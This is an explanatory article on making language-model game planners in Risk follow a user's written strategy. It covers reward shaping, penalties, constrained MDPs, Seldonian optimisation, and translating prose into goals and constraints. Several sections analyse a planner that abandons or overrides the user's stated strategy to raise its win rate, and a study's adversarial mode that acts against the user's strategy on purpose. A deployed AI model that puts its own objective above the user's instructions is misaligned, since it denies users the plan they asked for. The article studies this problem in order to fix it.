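# Making language-model planners follow a user's strategy instead of a generic objective

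## What does it mean for a planner to follow a user's strategy?

An automated planner is a program that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns the steps to reach that goal. Many recent planners use a language model for part of this work, so a user can describe in ordinary prose both what the planner should achieve and how, such as by holding one region first, keeping out of another, or taking on one opponent at a time. Most planners also try to raise a score, such as the chance of winning, and the actions that raise it may not be the ones the user asked for. Much of the direct research on this conflict uses the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and roll dice to fight over territory.

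### One position, two moves

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, give a worked example with three players. Grey holds all of the continent Red with only five troops and has nine more in Yellow. Black has troops in Blue, in Purple and on one territory of Green. The user plays White, places troops last, and puts all 14 in Purple, with seven on the territory Purple_E, five on Purple_C and two on Purple_D. The user explains that Purple needs every available troop for its defence. The user is not keen on battles, wants to beat Black first because fighting two people at once seems too much, and plans to avoid Red for now because it looks like the hardest continent to control.

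Now suppose the planner's only goal is to win. Players receive bonus troops for each continent they hold, so Grey is about to collect a bonus for Red. The only way into Red is from Green_D, which is empty, to Red_A, where Grey has a single troop. The planner might put most of White's troops on Green_D and break Grey's hold on Red in the first turn. This preference is invented for illustration, since Tambwekar and colleagues give no winning odds for the position, but it is plausible. The program in *Using Graph Convolutional Networks and TD(λ) to play the game of Risk* (2020), which learned to play to win, went for continents that looked easy to take and attacked strong players to stop them from holding continents.

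The user's account of how to play (defend Purple, deal with Black first, stay out of Red) is a *strategy*. It describes how to pursue victory but leaves individual actions open, such as whether Purple_C should get five troops or four. The chance of winning is a *generic objective*, a score defined the same way for every user. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), for instance, every language model plays Risk with the same target, control of 65% of the territories.

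Tambwekar and colleagues break a strategy down into goals and constraints. A *goal*, in their sense, is a quality the user wants more or less of, with a weight attached, such as the number of battles (this user wants few) or fighting opponents one at a time (this user wants that a lot). A *constraint* is a condition that a plan either meets or breaks. They list three for the Purple strategy: White must have troops on Purple, must not have troops on Red, and must place at least seven troops to defend a country effectively. A planner must never break a hard constraint but may break a soft one and take a penalty.

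*Intent* is what the user wanted the strategy to achieve, including anything they left unsaid, and it can differ from the constraints even in this small example. If the seven-troop rule applies to every country White holds, the user's own placement breaks it on Purple_C and Purple_D. Presumably the user meant it only for Purple_E, where an attack from Red would arrive. The user also gave a reason for the ban on Red and added "for now", so if Grey later left Red almost empty, a planner that still refused to enter would follow the constraint but might not serve the user's intent.

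### The reduced game

The Georgia Tech group that produced this example uses a smaller map than the commercial game, with 21 territories on five continents: three in Red, four each in Yellow and Blue, and five each in Green and Purple. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same university, mentions six continents, but its prompt for the language models lists the same five. Colours replace real country names so that participants' associations with real places do not affect their choices. Most links between continents run one way. For example, Red_B can attack Purple_E but cannot be attacked from it.

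The game opens with a draft. The two opponents place 14 troops each, and the user then places 14 on any territories that are still empty. After that, every turn has three phases:

- In the reinforce phase, a player receives new troops according to the territories and continents that player holds, and assigns them.
- In the attack phase, a player may attack neighbouring territories. The attacker commits up to three troops to a round and the defender up to two, each side rolls dice to match, and the two sides compare their rolls from the highest down. The lower roll loses a troop, and the defender wins ties.
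- In the freemove phase, a player may shift troops between connected territories.

The game ends when the user's side has no troops left or controls the whole map.

*Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human-AI tasks* (2023) adapts the same simulator and explains the choice of Risk by noting that players can pursue contrasting strategies to win. If only one style of play ever won, a user's strategy would be either that style or a mistake, and there would be little to study.

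Tambwekar and colleagues treat the opening placement as a stand-in for a player's strategy over the whole game, because it largely determines what the player can do later. This is reasonable for "defend Purple" but weaker for other parts of the same strategy. Only the attack phase can show whether White attacks Black first, and the ban on Red has no effect during the draft because Grey already occupies every territory in Red.

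### States, actions and reward

Alrashedy and colleagues describe planning in the standard terms of a finite-horizon Markov decision process, which is a model of step-by-step choice. A *state* is the situation at one moment: here, who holds which territory and with how many troops. The *actions* are what the planner may do in that state, and together they form its action set. A *transition* function gives the state that follows each action, possibly with some chance involved, as with dice. A *reward* function gives a number for each action in each state. The *horizon* is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions over those steps. (A *policy* is broader: it is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the planner might meet.) The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward:

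$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1}$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ is the reward for the second, and so on. The horizon is $H$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ usually lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73.

This formula leaves out the user's wishes unless a designer adds them. The Risk simulator of Tambwekar and colleagues has four reward functions. The simplest rewards winning and penalizes losing. The one they recommend also rewards successful actions and completed phases, but weights winning ten times as heavily as the rest. None of the four depends on what the user wrote, so a win by way of Red earns the same reward as a win by way of Purple. To make the planner follow the strategy, a designer has to change one of the formula's parts. The designer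 can remove actions from the action set, add terms to the reward, or train a policy that takes the strategy as an input.

### Where the language model sits

The term "language-model planner" covers two rather different designs. In one, the model reads the strategy and the map and proposes actions, such as three troops for Green_C, and another procedure then checks and compares the proposals. The main system of Alrashedy and colleagues works this way.

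In the other design, the model writes a formal problem and a solver finds the answer. Alrashedy and colleagues also built a system of this kind for comparison. A small ChatGPT model reads the strategy, picks out the constraints that apply and gives each goal a weight. OR-Tools, Google's optimisation library, then finds the troop placements that satisfy the constraints, and the system selects the one with the highest weighted goal score. If no placement satisfies all the constraints, the system keeps the largest subset that still allows a solution.

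The two designs fail in different ways. A model that proposes actions may never suggest the placement the user had in mind, and checking its proposals afterwards can't add it. A solver searches reliably, but if the strategy is misread, it gives an exact answer to the wrong problem. As Alrashedy and colleagues point out, the solver design is also harder to apply to new domains, because someone has to write a constraint model by hand for each one.

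### Tree search

Either way, the planner has to search through many possibilities. In the example position, White can distribute 14 troops over 11 empty territories in 1,961,256 ways, even before any attacks are considered. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method that Alrashedy and colleagues build on, avoids trying everything. It grows a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions. Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree, favouring branches that have scored well so far but also giving some weight to those with few visits. At the edge of the tree, the search adds one or more new actions and estimates how good the resulting states are, either by playing the game onwards or with a scoring formula. It then uses that estimate to update the score of every branch along the path. After a set number of rounds, the planner takes the best path it has found.

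Constraints can shrink this tree, but how much depends heavily on their wording. The user in the example put all troops in Purple, and a constraint requiring that leaves 120 of the 1.96 million placements. The listed constraint, "Have troops on Purple", leaves about 94% of the placements, and "No troops on Red" removes none. A planner could satisfy both of these constraints and still scatter White's troops across the map, which this user would hardly recognise as their strategy.

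### Commander's intent

Tambwekar and colleagues take their model of instruction from the military, where *commander's intent* is an established way to tell subordinates the purpose of an operation without dictating every step. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a doctrine manual on command, traces the approach to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke thought that no plan could extend with any certainty past the first encounter with the main enemy force. He therefore believed commanders should issue only essential orders, name the principal objective, and leave the tactical details to the officers on the spot.

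American officers studied the Prussian victories and brought the idea home. In *Commander's Intent* (1995), a history of the concept, Patterson finds it in the U.S. Army's first formal doctrine, the Field Service Regulations of 1905. The regulations included an order paragraph headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Eben Swift, the officer who did most to introduce the idea, held that a senior commander should make the goal clear and never describe how to achieve it.

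Later versions restored the "how". The current Australian definition, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes, covers an operation's "purpose, method and end state", and often its constraints and resources. But a critique from NDU Press (2018), the U.S. National Defense University's publisher, complains that American intent statements have become too wordy and resemble long lists of tasks.

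Tambwekar and colleagues define commander's intent as a set of goals plus a set of constraints, which is closer to the Australian definition than to Swift's. Under Swift's definition, the commander names the objective and the subordinate finds the way, so a Prussian officer who found a better route to the objective was doing what the commander wanted. In Risk, the rules already set the objective, which is to win, and nearly everything the user adds is about how to win. A planner that finds a better route to victory through Red is therefore overriding the user.

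### Advice to a planner

AI researchers have wanted to direct planners in this way for at least thirty years. In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (1996), Karen Myers of the research institute SRI International objected that planning systems worked as black boxes. They took a domain description and a set of goals and produced a plan over which the user had very little influence. Myers proposed an Advisable Planner that would also accept advice on how to accomplish the goals. The project overview, *Advisable Planning Systems* (1996), extends this to advice about the problem-solving process as well as the solution.

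*Domain Metatheories* (Myers, 2000) explains the mechanism with examples from travel planning. The underlying planner is hierarchical, meaning it breaks a large task, such as a holiday, into smaller ones until it reaches steps someone can carry out. Role advice concerns who or what fills a part in the plan, for instance that hotels in Scotland should have three stars. Method advice concerns how a task is done, for instance that the traveller should not fly between cities less than 200 miles apart. The system turns each piece of advice into constraints on the planner's choices. Under strict enforcement, the user gets no plan if none can satisfy all the advice. Myers also developed a relaxed form of enforcement for such cases.

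The Advisable Planner already had most of the modern design, in which a system turns high-level guidance into constraints and a planner works within them. But it could not interpret free prose. Users had to write their advice in a structured language built on labels that a developer had attached to the domain beforehand (air, land or water for transport; hotel, motel or camp for lodging), and they could not express advice that needed a missing label. Language models remove much of that burden, but they have to infer which constraints a paragraph of ordinary writing implies, and they can get this wrong without anyone noticing.

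### Following, ignoring, opposing

*Adherence* is the degree to which a plan or course of action follows the stated strategy. To compare adherence with its alternatives, Alrashedy and colleagues had people play Risk with a system in three modes. The system follows the user's strategy in the aligned mode, ignores it and optimises only for winning in the agnostic mode, and deliberately acts against it in the adversarial mode.

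In the example position, an aligned planner keeps White's troops in Purple and attacks Black first. An agnostic planner goes wherever the chance of winning is highest, which might be Green_D. An adversarial planner might leave Purple undefended and attack Grey and Black together. Because it opposes the user's strategy rather than trying to lose, it could even win more often than an aligned planner if that strategy is poor. If defending Purple had also been White's best chance of winning, the aligned and agnostic planners would have placed the same troops on the same territories, and an observer could not have told from the board which one had considered the user's strategy.

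## Why does a generic objective pull a planner off the strategy?

A planner that maximises a score follows the user's strategy only when that strategy is also the best way to raise the score. In an invented Risk position, White has two plans. Plan A sends troops into Red, against the user's strategy, and wins with probability 0.62. Plan B defends Purple, as the user asked, and wins with probability 0.55. A planner that maximises the chance of winning picks A.

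A stronger planner picks A more reliably. Suppose the planner doesn't know the two probabilities, so it plays out some simulated games for each plan and picks the plan with more wins. With 25 games per plan, it picks A about 69% of the time, and the user gets plan B in nearly a third of cases by luck. With 100 games per plan the figure for A is 84%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.9%. The weak planner followed the strategy more often only because its estimates were noisy. (Had B been the better plan, the extra games would have made the planner follow the strategy more often.)

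### Hints and reward shaping

The mildest fix is to give the planner a hint to choose the plan that follows the strategy when two plans are equally likely to win. The hint changes nothing here because the plans aren't equally likely to win.

A designer might instead try *reward shaping*, which means adding small rewards along the way to guide a planner or learner whose main reward arrives only at the end of the game. For example, White could earn something for each step towards a strong Purple. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a number for every state, and adds this term to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$:

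$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a game of $H$ moves, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the designer gives finished games a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every plan starts from the same position, so every plan's total changes by the same amount.

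In the example, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the potential measures the strength of White's hold on Purple. The potential is 0.1 at the start, 0.5 after plan B's opening and 0 after plan A's. Plan B gains 0.4 in the opening, then loses 0.5 by the end of the game. Plan A loses 0.1 in the opening and nothing afterwards. Both plans end up 0.1 lower, at 0.52 for A and 0.45 for B, so A is still ahead by 0.07.

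*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the result doesn't depend on the quality of the potential. The same plan ranks first whether the potential captures the user's strategy perfectly or captures its exact opposite. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the best actions also stay the same when the potential depends on the history of the game, for instance on whether White dealt with Black first, provided that the potential ends at zero and the shaping uses the same discount as the reward. If a planner stops searching before the game is over, and the potential at that point isn't zero, the last term remains and can change the choice. In that case, the designer has added a bonus for reaching certain positions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

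Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates are set by the potential. A strategy expressed as a potential therefore acts as a first guess. It may lead the learner to try Purple early, but enough experience of winning and losing will override it.

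Shaping exists to speed up learning, so none of this is a flaw in it. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in the classical setting, the original objective is still used to judge the result. But a user with a strategy wants the result judged by a different standard.

### Penalties

Added rewards that don't have this form can change which plan is best. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to such rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change the best plan, and that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer games. In Risk, a bonus for each turn that White holds Purple could reward the planner for delaying a win.

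A user with a strategy, though, wants to change which plan scores best. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any plan that breaks the strategy. The scoring formula in Alrashedy and colleagues' Risk planner contains a penalty for broken constraints. With the penalty, plan A scores $0.62 - \lambda$ and plan B still scores 0.55, so the planner picks B if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.07.

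The 0.07 figure applies only to this position. In another, the best plan that breaks the strategy might win with probability 0.80 and the best plan that follows it with probability 0.50, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.30. A penalty of 0.10, chosen by studying the first position, would keep the planner on the strategy in that position but not in the second. To choose the right penalty in advance, the designer would need to know how well the best plan of each kind does, and working that out is most of the planning problem.

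In the simple case, a large enough penalty keeps the planner on the strategy. The chance of winning can't exceed 1, so a penalty above 1 outweighs any gain from a plan that is certain to break the strategy. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves more generally that if the state includes a running total of the costs so far, every optimal policy satisfies the constraint on expected cost once the penalty is large enough.

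But because Risk has dice, a plan may have only a chance of breaking the strategy. Suppose a plan wins with probability 0.62 and has a 5% chance of leaving White fighting two opponents. Under a penalty of 1 it scores 0.57, which still beats plan B. An infinite penalty would exclude this plan, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that uses one so that violations almost surely never occur. But an infinite penalty might exclude every plan White has, because opponents can attack whenever they like. A huge penalty also suits only hard constraints. A user who would rather stay out of Red, but would go in for an extra 0.30 chance of winning, has a soft constraint.

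### Constraints

The alternative is to keep the score unchanged and pick the plan with the highest chance of winning among those that follow the strategy. This selects plan B in the first position and the 0.50 plan in the second, without any tuning.

The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines it as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions. One of them, $r_0$, is the objective. Each of the others must reach a threshold $\theta_i$:

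$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(r_i) \ge \theta_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

Here $V^\pi(r)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average under reward function $r$. To keep White out of Red, a designer could set $r_1$ to −1 whenever White enters Red and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 0.

Penalties and constraints are close relatives. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, an argument for using constraints in deep learning, show that for *convex* problems (roughly, problems whose trade-off between objective and constraint curves only one way) the right penalty coefficient makes the constrained solution a solution of the penalised problem as well. Outside that class, there may be no such coefficient. A third plan is enough to produce this failure:

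| Plan | Chance of winning | Share of new troops outside Purple |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 100% |
| C | 0.57 | 50% |
| B | 0.55 | 0% |

Suppose the user says that in any one game, no more than half of the new troops may go outside Purple. The best plan within this limit is C. If we replace the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the share of troops outside Purple, C beats A only when $\lambda$ is above 0.10 and beats B only when $\lambda$ is below 0.04, so no value of $\lambda$ selects C. As $\lambda$ grows, the planner switches directly from A, which breaks the limit, to B, which is stricter than the user asked for. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a smooth problem, minimising $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit, where every coefficient leads to one end of the range or the other.

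Even when a suitable coefficient exists, it can take many tries to find. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none produced 70%. The closest one that met the requirement reached 74% accuracy. They then used a method that raises the coefficient while the constraint is violated and lowers it when the constraint is met with a margin. This method reached the target for 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked.

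Users can also check a constraint more easily than a penalty coefficient. A Risk player understands "no more than half my troops," and anyone can see if a designer changes it to two thirds. A coefficient of 0.07 means little by itself, and lowering it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences that a user is willing to trade off, which fits the distinction between hard and soft constraints.

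Constrained MDPs usually limit averages. If a user allows plan A in at most 10% of games, the best policy plays A in a random 10% of games and B in the rest, for an overall chance of winning of 0.557. No fixed penalty singles out this policy. With a penalty below 0.07 the planner always plays A, above 0.07 it always plays B, and at exactly 0.07 every mixture scores the same. The blog post makes the general point that, even with the ideal coefficients, the penalised problem can have many solutions that don't solve the constrained one. It also notes that random behaviour is hard to defend where people expect accountability. Presumably a user who found out that the planner drops the strategy in a tenth of games would not be reassured by the average. But ruling out randomness makes planning harder, because deciding whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no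 efficient general method is known.

Fixed weights can't enforce some requirements, even when nothing explicitly allows the agent to break them. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. If one region gives more reward than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the less rewarding one, and if they give the same reward, it has no reason to divide its time between them. A user who wants White to keep reinforcing both Purple and Green would run into the same problem. The paper solves it by letting the weights change during play and including them in the state, so the weight on a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and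 colleagues (2021) show that a broader class of goals, which includes constrained MDPs, can't in general be written as one fixed reward.

### Constraints with a stated confidence

A planner can check "no troops on Red" by looking at the plan. "Avoid fighting two opponents at once" is harder, because it depends on dice and on what the opponents do, and the planner has to estimate it from a limited number of games. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, developed a framework for this kind of constraint. They call it *Seldonian* optimisation, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*:

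$$\max_{a} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

In this formula, $a$ is a learning algorithm, $D$ is the data it learns from and $a(D)$ is the solution it returns. The function $g_i$ is positive when the solution shows more of some unwanted behaviour than the user allows, and $\delta_i$ is the probability of failure the user will accept. The designer therefore has to find an *algorithm* that rarely returns a bad solution, whatever data it receives.

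Their algorithms use one part of the data to choose a promising candidate and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't show with enough confidence that the candidate stays within the limits, the algorithm returns "no solution found". Suppose a Risk user allows fights with two opponents in at most 5% of games and wants 95% confidence. If plan B leads to such a fight in 3 of 100 test games, the planner should return no solution, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6% (the upper end of an exact binomial bound). With such fights in 30 of 1,000 games, the bound falls to about 4% and the plan passes.

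Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the algorithm had to improve a rule for insulin doses without making low blood sugar more common. They compared it with a standard learning algorithm whose reward already penalised low blood sugar. The standard algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The two algorithms were otherwise very similar, so the Seldonian algorithm's statistical test probably explains the difference. The standard algorithm's reward penalised the right outcome, but the algorithm relied on estimates from too little data.

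Tambwekar and colleagues intend the goals and constraints they extract from language to be used in Seldonian optimisation. They describe this method as optimising an objective under constraints, but don't mention the confidence level or the option of returning no solution. Their participants supplied goals and constraints but no acceptable failure rates, so someone would still have to choose the rates.

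### Strategies that no single reward captures

A designer could at least try to write each of the strategies so far as a reward, but this is not always possible with a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the present, such as the current state and action, and not on what came before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a user who picks out a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures that set if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie with each other. The paper proves that no Markov reward captures some of these sets. One example is an agent on a grid whose task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

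A small Risk strategy has the same structure. White attacks on two successive turns and can attack either Black or Grey each time. The user's strategy is "pick one opponent and stick with them". Black then Black is acceptable, and so is Grey then Grey, but switching is not. Assume that on the second turn the state contains no record of whom White attacked on the first. Let $b_1$ and $g_1$ be the rewards for attacking Black and Grey on the first turn, and $b_2$ and $g_2$ the rewards on the second. Whatever numbers the designer chooses,

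$$(b_1+b_2)+(g_1+g_2) = (b_1+g_2)+(g_1+b_2)$$

The left side is the sum of the two acceptable policies' scores, and the right side is the sum of the two unacceptable policies' scores. Since the left side can't be larger, the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives another way to see this: if two policies are both optimal under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too.

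Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of them, Markov rewards failed to capture some of the sets, and they failed more often when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets in tiny environments aren't human strategies, so the exact failure rates mean little for Risk. The trend is more suggestive, because the strategy "pick one opponent" deliberately allows two very different courses of play.

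If the user would be content with either opponent, the designer can work around this by rewarding attacks on Black, but then the planner is no longer free to choose Grey when Grey is the better target. The designer can also record in the state whom White attacked last, so that a reward can penalize switching. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a later analysis of when rewards can express goals, reports that a simple construction of this kind resolves a counterexample from Abel and colleagues. This approach requires the designer to know in advance what the planner must remember for each strategy.

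The remaining option is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Two are enough for the Risk strategy, which no single reward can express. The first gives +1 for attacking Black on the first turn and −1 for attacking Black on the second. The second gives the same amounts with the signs reversed. Sticking with one opponent scores 0 on both, while switching scores −1 on one of them, so a planner that must keep both totals at 0 or above can only stick. This works only for deterministic policies, because a planner that tosses a coin on each turn also averages 0 on both.

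### Preference or belief

Whether plan B is the right choice at 0.55 depends on why the user wants it. The user who put 14 troops in Purple gave two kinds of reasons. A dislike of battles is a *preference about means*, since it concerns how the game goes regardless of who wins. The worries about fighting on two fronts and holding Red are *beliefs about what wins*.

Evidence about winning can correct a user's beliefs but not their tastes. If the user avoids Red because it seems like a losing move, then 0.62 against 0.55 is a good reason to reconsider. If the user just doesn't enjoy battles, avoiding Red means about seven fewer wins in every hundred games, which the user may be happy to accept.

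The right repair also depends on this distinction. Suppose a user has a preference and would give up as much as 0.10 of the chance of winning to satisfy it. A fixed penalty of 0.10 suits this user, because the planner then selects plan B when following the strategy would lower the chance of winning by 0.07, and abandons the strategy when the loss would be 0.30. If the preference is absolute, a constraint is better. If the user has a mistaken belief, a constraint makes the planner act on the mistake, and a penalty does so whenever the loss is small enough. The planner's estimates, rather than the user's belief, may be wrong, for example if its simulated opponents play differently from the real ones. Whether a planner should ever override the user based on its estimates is a separate question.

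The data that Tambwekar and colleagues collected don't distinguish a user who dislikes battles from one who thinks battles lose games. Each example holds a map, a written strategy, a troop placement, and a set of goals and constraints, with no field for the user's reasons. Both users could give the number of battles a score of −100. The written strategy sometimes contains the reason, but the list of numbers and conditions made from it does not. A planner could recover the reason by asking whether the user would still want the strategy if it lowered the chance of winning.

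## How is a plain-language strategy turned into goals and constraints?

Before a planner can use a strategy written in prose in its search, a person or a program has to turn the strategy into conditions the planner can check and qualities it can score. Tambwekar and colleagues call this task automatic strategy translation and built a dataset for it from people's accounts of how they would play Risk.

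### The commander's intent dataset

The team recruited 230 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do short paid tasks. Participants took a tutorial and a quiz on the rules, then worked on five maps from a pool of 15, spending about ten minutes on each. For each map, they placed their opening troops, filled in a form about goals and constraints, and described the strategy in at least 200 characters of prose. The dataset has 1,053 examples, and the descriptions average 99 words.

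The form lists six goals. Participants scored each one from −100 (pursuing it would wreck the strategy) to 100 (the strategy depends on it):

- surround enemy territories
- occupy as many countries as possible
- keep troops close together
- have as many battles as possible
- fortify the borders of the continents you control
- fight opponents one at a time

For constraints, the form offers nine templates with a blank for a continent or a number:

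- have troops on a given continent
- have no troops on a given continent
- be able to reach a given continent in one move
- protect the borders of a given continent
- use at least a given number of troops to defend a continent
- use at least a given number of troops to defend a country
- hold at least a given number of countries
- have troops on at least a given number of continents
- have troops on at most a given number of continents

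Participants had to give at least three constraints and could give up to eight. On average they gave 5.6.

### Translating one strategy by hand

The user who put all 14 troops in Purple is a good test case. Tambwekar and colleagues list three constraints for this strategy but no goal scores, so the scores below are invented, based on what a careful reader might infer from the text.

| Goal | Evidence in the user's account | Possible score |
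|---|---|---|
| Surround enemy territories | None | 0 |
| Occupy as many countries as possible | All troops are in one continent | −50 |
| Keep troops close together | All troops are in one continent | 100 |
| Have as many battles as possible | Not keen on battles | −70 |
| Fortify borders | Wants to protect Purple | 90 |
| Fight opponents one at a time | Can't see how to fight two people at once | 100 |

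Other constraint templates fit the text just as well as the three printed constraints (troops on Purple, none on Red, at least seven troops to defend a country). For example, the user wants to protect Purple's borders, thinks defending Purple takes all 14 troops, and has troops on at most one continent. Combining this last constraint with "have troops on Purple" leaves only the 120 placements that put every troop in Purple. Two translators could therefore each choose only constraints that are true of the strategy and still give the planner very different problems.

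The template for the seven-troop rule has no blank for naming a country, so the rule's effect depends on how a program interprets it. Of the 120 placements, 6 pass if every country White occupies must meet the rule, 36 if only Purple_E must, and 105 if any one country meeting it is enough.

Parts of the strategy don't fit the form. No template names an opponent, so "beat Black first" becomes a high score for fighting opponents one at a time, which a planner could satisfy by starting with Grey. The user also wanted to avoid Red "for now", but the template for avoiding a continent has no time limit.

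### A small model trained for the task

Tambwekar and colleagues trained a program to fill in the form from the user's description and the troop placement. They started from RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. RoBERTa converts text into lists of numbers instead of writing answers. Small classifiers, one for each goal or constraint, then convert each list into a choice among fixed options. The team trained one copy of the model for goals and another for constraints.

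For goals, the team divided the scale from −100 to 100 into five equal ranges, and the classifier picks one. Training penalises the classifier both for giving the right range a low probability and for predictions far from that range. The second penalty accounts for the order of the ranges, since mistaking −80 for −40 is a smaller error than mistaking it for 80.

Constraints needed a different approach because participants listed them in no particular order. The model has eight slots, and it fills each one with one of 190 possible constraints or leaves it empty. An ordinary training loss compares slot 1 with the first constraint on the participant's list, slot 2 with the second, and so on, so it would heavily penalize a model that chose the right constraints but put them in a different order.

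Suppose a user listed "troops on Purple" and then "no troops on Red". In slot 1, the model gives "no troops on Red" a probability of 0.9 and "troops on Purple" 0.1. In slot 2, it gives "troops on Purple" 0.8 and "no troops on Red" 0.2. In the user's order, the probability of the right answer is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. With the two constraints swapped, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the loss is only 0.33. The team therefore used a loss that scores the model on whichever order suits its predictions best:

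$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order-agnostic}} = -\log \max_{O} P(O \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $O$ is one possible ordering of the user's constraints. Eight slots allow 40,320 orderings, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, finds the best one without trying them all. Training starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to this one. Presumably that gives the slots some initial structure, since the best ordering under an untrained model is close to random.

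A thousand examples is not much to learn from, so the team also made artificial ones. They generated 4,000 random sets of goals and constraints and used sentence patterns to write a description for each. For example, "I must have troops on Red" could become "I need a large army on Red". They trained the constraint model on these descriptions before training it on human-written ones. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, the additions raised accuracy on constraints from 62.6% to 68.2%. Leaving out any one of the troop placements, the artificial examples or the separate input marker for each slot lowered accuracy by two to three points. On goals, the best version raised accuracy only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

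### How the model compared with people and GPT-3.5

The researchers held back 30 examples for the main test. They showed 114 new people three maps each, with descriptions, and asked them to fill in the writer's form. They kept 270 responses after removing careless or confused ones. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did the same task with a 1,000-word prompt that included one worked example.

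| | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model's lead over both is statistically significant for goals and for constraints. If the researchers sorted people's scores into the same five ranges, people did only modestly better than chance on goals, since random guessing would get 1.2 right on average. In explaining its loss function, the paper counts a correctly empty constraint slot as a correct answer. If the test did too, someone who left the form blank would score about 2.4 out of 8, because users gave 5.6 constraints on average.

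The result also doesn't show that the model understands strategies better than people do. Answers in this test are judged against what the writer put on the form, and the model had seen about a thousand completed forms, so it could learn how participants tend to fill them in. Participants often scored keeping troops together near the top of the scale, so a high guess on that goal does well whatever the description says. The human readers and GPT-3.5 had each seen only one worked example. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

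### Why goal scores are harder to recover

All three did much worse on goals than on constraints. Tambwekar and colleagues think this is because participants had no common understanding of the scale. "Not keen on battles" might be −50 to one person and −70 to another. These scores fall in different ranges, so a reader who understands the sentence but writes −50 is marked wrong if the writer chose −70. People state many constraints almost outright ("I'm going to avoid Red"), but they rarely put a number on how much they dislike battles.

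A better language model may help only up to a point, because a user's description of a strategy often doesn't specify how much weight each goal should get. This is a problem for planners that add up weighted goals, since the weights determine what happens when two goals conflict. For example, if a user asks for strong borders and few battles, the planner still needs a way to choose between them when the only way to secure a border is to fight for it.

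### Form first, prose second

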